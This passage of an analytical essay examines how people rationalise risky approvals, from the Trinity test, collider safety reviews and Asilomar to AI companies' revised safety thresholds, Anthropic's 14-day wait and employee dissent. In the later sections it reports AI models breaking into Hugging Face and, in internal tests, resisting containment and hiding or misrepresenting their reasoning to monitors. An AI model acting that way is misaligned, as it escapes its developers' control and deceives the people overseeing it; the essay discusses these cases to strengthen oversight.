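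Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, estimated that the explosion would not reach the temperature or pressure needed to ignite the atmosphere. In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he said he had never believed in the danger and had found unjustified assumptions in Edward Teller's calculations. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists still couldn't call ignition impossible when they tested the bomb in July 1945.

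A year later, Teller and two colleagues set out a fuller argument in a classified report. Nuclear burning can spread only if it releases energy faster than the hot air loses it. They deliberately assumed that nitrogen was more reactive than it was likely to be, and still found that the air would always lose energy faster. The margin shrank at very high temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could produce such temperatures. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory measured the reaction with an accelerator built for the purpose and found that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed.

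The planet's survival is weak evidence that the physicists reasoned well, since even a reckless gamble with a 1% chance of disaster would have ended safely 99 times in 100. Stronger evidence is that a member of the project raised the danger, others did calculations instead of dismissing it, and those calculations could have shown that the danger was real. The decision to test the bomb before making the measurements is harder to defend. Everyone on Earth bore the remaining risk, which a small group had assessed in secret.

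### When the safety argument itself may be wrong

Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York commissioned a report on possible disasters before it started a new particle collider in 2000. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, did the same for its Large Hadron Collider, which started in 2008. Critics feared, among other things, that the collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The reviewers replied mainly that cosmic rays have hit the Earth and other bodies with more energy than the colliders' collisions for billions of years without destroying them.

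This argument had a gap, because a black hole created by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. So in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Cosmic rays hit these stars too, and many very old ones still exist.

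According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have not published a probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN, but Mangano put it at less than 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. The article's objection is that the chance of an error in such an estimate is much larger than the estimate itself.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this objection into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound. Then

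P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report's figure were 10⁻⁴⁰, the overall chance would still be about one in a million, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

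Assuming a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, though they note that errors may be rarer in the hard sciences. When the reported probability of a danger is already almost zero, correcting a flaw can raise it much more than it can lower it.

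A second, independent argument greatly reduces the risk from faulty arguments. If each argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in a million, and the risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion. The argument from dense stars reduces the risk by less, because it also relies on cosmic rays.

The one-in-a-million figure is an illustration and doesn't show that CERN's collider was dangerous. But a real one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people would mean 8,000 expected deaths, so a reviewer can't dismiss a risk just because its probability sounds tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the opposite worry, that people could block almost anything by imagining a large enough catastrophe, and replies that this hardly matters for AI, where the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. The worry matters more for colliders.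 Critics can say of any review that the reviewers might be wrong, so they ought to suggest where the mistake might be.

### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. One fear was that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do.

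They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and scientists would not yet attempt the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health issued rules in 1976 and later relaxed them.

Researchers tested the danger they feared by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. If the mice had become infected easily, that would have been a strong reason to keep the rules. This testing distinguishes the case from the history of the shuttle's O-rings, which it may otherwise resemble because a strict standard loosened while nothing went wrong.

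Most of the scientists at Asilomar wanted to get back to work, and they largely left biological weapons and wider ethical questions off the agenda. Wanting to resume could have biased them as much as it could any plant manager. Still, they had stopped voluntarily, and they agreed to keep some experiments on hold.

### GPT-2 and caution in hindsight

Caution can look mistaken afterwards too. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. It released only a small version at first because it worried that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. Some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone can now download far more capable models, so the delay is easy to mock.

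Suppose that releasing the full model at once had a 5% chance of causing $100 million in damage, that waiting nine months would prevent this damage, and that the delay would cost $1 million in lost research. Waiting would avoid an expected loss of $5 million at a cost of $1 million, so it would be the right choice. Yet 19 times out of 20 there would have been no damage to prevent, and the delay would look like a waste of money.

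The absence of serious misuse doesn't show that OpenAI was right either. The staged release may have given people time to prepare, or the risk may have been small all along. To judge the decision, one would need to know how likely OpenAI thought serious misuse was in February 2019, and what evidence would have made it withhold the full model in November. OpenAI explained its worries at some length but gave no probability.

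### Three marks of a sound permission

These cases suggest three marks of a sound permission that people can check without knowing how the decision turned out.

*A written estimate* from before the decision shows what the decision-maker believed at the time, so neither she nor her critics have to reconstruct it later. The estimate has to be definite enough that it could turn out wrong, but it doesn't have to be a single probability. The scientists at Asilomar sorted experiments by risk. Teller's group compared two rates of energy flow, though they wrote their report too late for it to serve as a record of the 1945 decision.

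There should also be *a result that would have led to refusal*. If the calculations had shown that burning air gained energy faster than it lost it, the physicists would have had no respectable case for the test. A refusal point means little if the check is unlikely to reach it even when the danger is real.

Finally, the decision-maker *should not change her reasons when one of them fails*. If an approval rests on two reasons and one fails, she should show that the other is enough or reopen the decision. NASA did neither when it again cited the second O-ring as a reason, years after tests had undermined it.

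The collider physicists are a harder case, because when they found a gap in one argument they turned to another. Okafor did much the same when her point about the pilot plant failed and she said instead that engineers always exaggerate. But Giddings and Mangano acknowledged the gap, and their calculations might have shown that dense stars couldn't stop a black hole either. No evidence about the valves or the alarms could have counted against Okafor's new reason. A replacement reason is acceptable if it gets at least as much scrutiny as the original and could have turned out to be wrong.

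Someone can want approval and still meet all three standards. Petrov would meet them if he wrote down his estimate for the newer valve, named the failure rate that would change his vote, and reopened the question if the valve's record proved unreliable. His plant could still explode, since even a correct estimate of 0.5% means one such plant in 200 will have a serious accident.

A rationaliser can imitate these marks, for example by deciding first and then writing an estimate to fit the decision. Earlier drafts may reveal this, especially if the estimate kept changing until it fell just below the limit.

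## Procedures meant to make rationalisation harder

Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that an official can judge a danger much more honestly by watching her own reasoning for signs of bias, because the processes that bias people work mostly outside their awareness. When she examines her reasoning, she finds only reasons that seem good to her.

Intelligence doesn't seem to protect people from rationalising. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite a 2013 review by Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, which found that people's tendency to favour their own side had little to do with how clever they were. The evidence on reasoning skills is more mixed. Experts also have more facts to choose from. An engineer with thirty years' experience knows more reasons to approve a plant than a newcomer does, as well as more reasons to refuse it.

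Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors' moral opinions with their behaviour. The match was weak, and about equally so for ethicists and other professors. Ethicists should have shown a closer match if they used their training to live by their principles, or to adjust their principles to suit their conduct. In studies by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their answers as much as it affected other people's. Afterwards, the philosophers were at least as likely as others to endorse a general principle that made their answers look consistent.

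Schwitzgebel and Ellis admit that the evidence on experts is limited, and philosophers differ from safety engineers, whose mistakes sometimes become obvious when something breaks. But self-inspection probably has the same problem in both groups. Most people think they are less biased than others, so someone who checks herself for bias will often find none and then trust her judgement more than before.

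The two philosophers have more hope for counterarguments, other people's points of view and predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The table lists procedures that use these methods or otherwise limit what a biased person can do.

| Procedure | Best evidence | How it can become a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Considering the opposite | Experiments on students | People think of a feeble objection and dismiss it |
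| Justifying the decision to an audience whose view is unknown | Many experiments | People guess the audience's view, or decide first |
| Imagining the failure in advance | A few experiments, which did not test real decisions | The team lists the usual problems and changes nothing |
| Safety messages about near misses | Experiments and NASA's records | Staff file reports that nobody reads |
| Independent reviewers who can stop a project | A field experiment on independence, but only cases on the power to stop | The reviewer signs without reading, as happened with the Nimrod safety case |
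| Thresholds fixed in advance | Experiments on hiring, and cases in safety | The company rewrites the threshold or repeats the test |
| A compulsory wait | None yet | Staff prepare the work and start when the wait ends |
| Written answers to dissent | Cases | A manager writes a reply and carries on |

### Considering the opposite

In 1984 Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a remedy for the bias that Lord and Lepper had found five years earlier. Supporters and opponents of capital punishment again read two studies with opposite findings. The researchers told some participants to be as fair as a judge or juror, and others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study's methods the same way if it had produced the opposite result.

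Asking participants to be fair made no real difference, and they still favoured the study they agreed with. Those who imagined the opposite result judged the two studies much more evenly. In a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality, drawing attention to the opposite possibility again did more than asking people to be fair.

Asking a biased person to imagine the opposite result gives her a specific question to answer, whereas telling her to be fair gives her nothing to do, because she usually thinks she is being fair already. Okafor, for example, used a year without an accident at the pilot plant as evidence that the full plant was safe. She could ask herself whether she would have accepted an explosion at the pilot plant as evidence that the full plant was dangerous, or would have said that pilot plants are too different to compare.

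The method failed in Kamin and Rachlinski's bridge experiment, where asking jurors to imagine other outcomes did not make them blame the city less. The jurors already knew the flood had happened, which may have made the alternatives hard to take seriously. The method worked for Lord's participants, but they did not stand to lose a bonus by changing their minds.

### An audience whose view nobody knows

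People who expect to justify a judgement often think harder about it, but perhaps only about how to defend it. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), a review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, has a legitimate reason to ask, cares about accuracy, and is more interested in how people reached their judgement than in which answer they gave.

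People who know what their audience thinks tend to move towards that view, because agreeing is the easiest way to avoid an argument. If they have already committed themselves to a position, they look for ways to defend it.

Most safety reviews don't meet these conditions. An engineer usually knows whether her chief executive wants approval, and she often writes her justification after the company has announced an opening date. On the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers made clear what they thought of the engineers' case before Thiokol's executives left the call to reconsider it.

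A company could come closer by waiting until the engineers have finished their analysis and choosing a reviewer at random from a panel that includes sceptics and enthusiasts. The reviewer would then have to judge the reasoning rather than the eventual result.

### Imagining the failure

In a *premortem*, the members of a team assume that their project has already failed disastrously. Working alone, each member writes down reasons for the failure, and then they take turns reading them out. Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, popularised the method. Someone who raises a problem late on an ordinary committee can seem disloyal, which is less likely in a premortem because everyone has been asked to raise problems.

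The evidence is encouraging but indirect. In experiments published in 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened. In a 2010 study by Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins, a premortem lowered people's confidence in a plan for handling a flu epidemic more than ordinary criticism or a list of pros and cons did.

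Longer lists and lower confidence are improvements only if the plan had faults and people then fix them. A premortem would also lower a team's confidence in a sound plan. Barkett and colleagues recommend premortems before AI models are released, and want teams to describe the chain of decisions that could lead to a failure. They think this would reveal how much risk people have silently accepted. They base their argument on past accidents, none of which was a test of the method.

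### Messages that help people notice near misses

Because a near miss can reassure people, Dillon, Tinsley and colleagues looked for conditions in which people recognise it as a near miss. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events*, a study of NASA's uncrewed missions, found that an emphasis on safety and high project stakes each led to more reports of near misses, and that the two together had an additional effect.

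NASA's records alone can't show that the emphasis on safety caused the extra reports. Leaders may talk about safety more when a mission is going badly, and a troubled mission has more near misses to report. The researchers therefore also ran laboratory experiments, which confirmed that each condition separately made people more likely to distinguish a near miss from a success.

Safety messages are inexpensive, and both field and laboratory evidence supports them, which is better support than most of the other procedures have. But a report only helps if somebody acts on it. NASA recorded the burned O-rings year after year and its engineers analysed them each time, but NASA kept launching the shuttle.

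### Reviewers who can say no

The best evidence that a reviewer's independence matters comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

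Under the usual system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new system, they reported more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which change mattered most. Many of the false reports were probably lies, and an auditor who sincerely wants to please a client may be harder to correct.

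Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the power to stop a project. Past cases suggest that this power isn't enough if the reviewer's superiors feel the same pressure as the company. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but Barkett and colleagues note that its managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to have safety teams that can delay or halt a release and that managers under pressure to ship can't overrule. They also want outside evaluators who don't need the developer's permission or money, and admire America's National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently and publishes its findings in full. However, the board can only make recommendations and can't ground an aircraft.

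Zvi calls Anthropic and OpenAI's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access an excellent commitment, but writes that the companies have withheld some of that access to protect their intellectual property. He also doubts that audits and mandatory tests will have "teeth", because a company could game them if it wanted to. Even an evaluator with complete access would need someone with the authority to act on her findings. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing and for the government to be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

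A reviewer who can say no may refuse too often, like a regulator who delays a good medicine, so someone should check her refusals as well.

### Fixing the threshold before the result

If a committee decides how much danger is acceptable before it learns how dangerous a plant is, it can't adjust the limit to fit what it finds. People do adjust their standards in this way. Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe a 2002 study in which participants evaluated college applicants who had either good test scores or good school records, but not both. More prejudiced participants tended to think test scores mattered more when a Black applicant had low scores, and school records mattered more when the applicant had a weak record.

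In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked participants to assess a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants tended to decide that the job required whichever strength the man had. This bias disappeared among participants who had to commit to the criteria before they learned the candidates' sex. The appointments were imaginary, but a safety committee can shift its criteria in the same way. It could give test results the most weight if they are good, and favour operating experience if they aren't.

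Even when the threshold is fixed, staff can adjust the measurement. Suppose a company promises not to release any model that fails a test for a dangerous capability, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each time. If staff can change the settings, repeat the test and keep the best result, the model has an 83% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The company therefore has to decide beforehand how many times it will run the test and which results will count.

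### How AI companies have revised their thresholds

AI developers can rewrite the capability thresholds they publish. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) defends frequent revision. Karnofsky argues that a mature science of AI risk could take decades to develop, so companies should publish rough commitments early, try them out and improve them, as they do with their products. He thinks critics should worry less about a lack of rigour than about how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve the questions they have listed as open. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company. These ties are a reason to examine his argument, but they don't refute it.

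If he is right, a revision isn't suspicious in itself. It matters what prompted it and whether it made approval easier.

#### Anthropic's promise to define the next level

Anthropic once sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. In September 2023 it promised to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The promise was useful because it would have fixed the next threshold before Anthropic had a model that might cross it.

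In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, after tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the company had not kept its original promise. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and said that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but that policy lacked the detailed tests for warning signs that the 2023 version had also promised.

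Anthropic gave a reason based on how the policy was organised and cited no new evidence that the danger was smaller. The change made the release easier to permit, since Anthropic no longer had to finish these tests first. However, it had changed the policy seven months before the release, and it did apply the stricter ASL-3 protections. Anthropic left the dropped promise out of its main list of revisions, although a marked-up copy linked from the same page included it.

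In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training, which also made it easier to permit a known danger. The company explained the decision mainly by pointing to its competitors. Competitors' behaviour can be a good reason to change a policy, but it is not evidence that a model is safer.

#### OpenAI's stricter requirements

By contrast, OpenAI introduced new monitoring after its models broke into Hugging Face. This monitoring added about 20% to the computing required, so the response went beyond changing written policy. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also revising its Preparedness Framework in August, when its model Astra was approaching the Critical threshold for hacking.

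In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to cross the threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. Crossing the threshold required OpenAI to use stronger safeguards, but not to abandon the model.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. By November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release. It had also decided to train frontier models without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face incident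 showed why the company shouldn't rely only on isolating its models.

These changes responded to new safety evidence and made permission harder to get, but they have gaps. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so for now it can proceed with less than a full safety case. Its internal advisory group "may" review decisions, and OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

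A developer could keep Karnofsky's freedom to revise without loosening a threshold for a model it already has. It could apply stricter rules at once, but apply looser ones only to models it starts training after the change. Staff who wanted to release the current model would then gain nothing by weakening the policy.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

Along with the training delay, Amodei announced a 14-day wait as an experiment to stop each new frontier model from immediately helping to build its successor. This could matter because, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

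Unlike a threshold, a compulsory wait doesn't require staff to agree that a particular model is dangerous, so they have less to rationalise about. But Anthropic's wait ends after 14 days whatever staff have learned, because Anthropic hasn't tied it to any test that the model must pass. It would be a stronger safeguard if it continued after the 14 days until a test produced a specific result.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage, so the waits would add at most 84 days. Amodei himself recommends waits of 60 to 90 days, which would add 360 to 540 days over six generations. Amodei wants the law to impose the longer wait on every developer,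 and says that Anthropic may lengthen its own.

Tech Trenches objects to the exemption for safety, security and alignment research because Anthropic decides which projects count. The line isn't always clear, since a new model that finds errors in training software could make the next model both safer and more capable. During the wait, a researcher who wanted to use the new model would have an incentive to describe the project as safety work. Anthropic could make such mislabelling harder by having an outside evaluator classify doubtful projects before the model is ready.

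### Dissent inside the companies

Outsiders can't examine a model that a company hasn't released, so the company's employees may be the only people who can say that its official account is wrong. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had been hard to contain or control, and some had hidden their reasoning or written misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees who understood the consequences of a release feared that executives would put profit before safety.

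OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe", which is a good point because the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold back, even to its own disadvantage. Neither company said how many employees share these doubts.

If the two companies have 5,000 employees and 1% of them would call any new model too dangerous, a reporter could find 50 worried people before every release, whether or not the model was unusually risky. It would be a serious warning if half the staff called one model too dangerous when hardly anyone had said that about the last. The companies could measure this with an anonymous survey that asks the same question before each release.

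David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic*. He had led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, he argued that the company released systems and then strengthened safeguards when problems appeared, and that "the time for trial and error is over". He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants or busy airports. thezvi quotes him as saying that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

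Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that OpenAI said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Joshua Achiam, who works at OpenAI, called the core of Robinson's criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

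Robinson's complaint conflicts with Karnofsky's case for trying things and improving them. An exchange that thezvi reproduces helps show where they disagree. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, regrets helping to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing systems gradually and learning from their use. An OpenAI employee known as roon replied that the practice had been a great success, because it would be how people learned that going further was too dangerous. Brundage agreed that some lessons require experience, but he objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, since this speeds up the release without teaching anyone much. A developer that calls a release an experiment should therefore be able to say what it expects to learn and why it couldn't learn this more safely.

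A resignation is better evidence of sincerity than an anonymous remark, because the person gives up their job. It doesn't prove them right, and it removes them from the decisions they were worried about. Staff who stay may also hesitate to speak if they are unsure what they are allowed to disclose. OpenAI had recently dismissed three researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Mint. Such rules can be necessary, but they make a safe way to object internally more important.

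Barkett and colleagues propose that companies record safety objections formally, answer them in writing and pass them to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to release. With this procedure, people in Florida and Alabama would at least have known on the night before Challenger's launch that Thiokol's engineers still objected. A company that kept every objection, including those that proved unfounded, could also work out how often its dissenters had been right.
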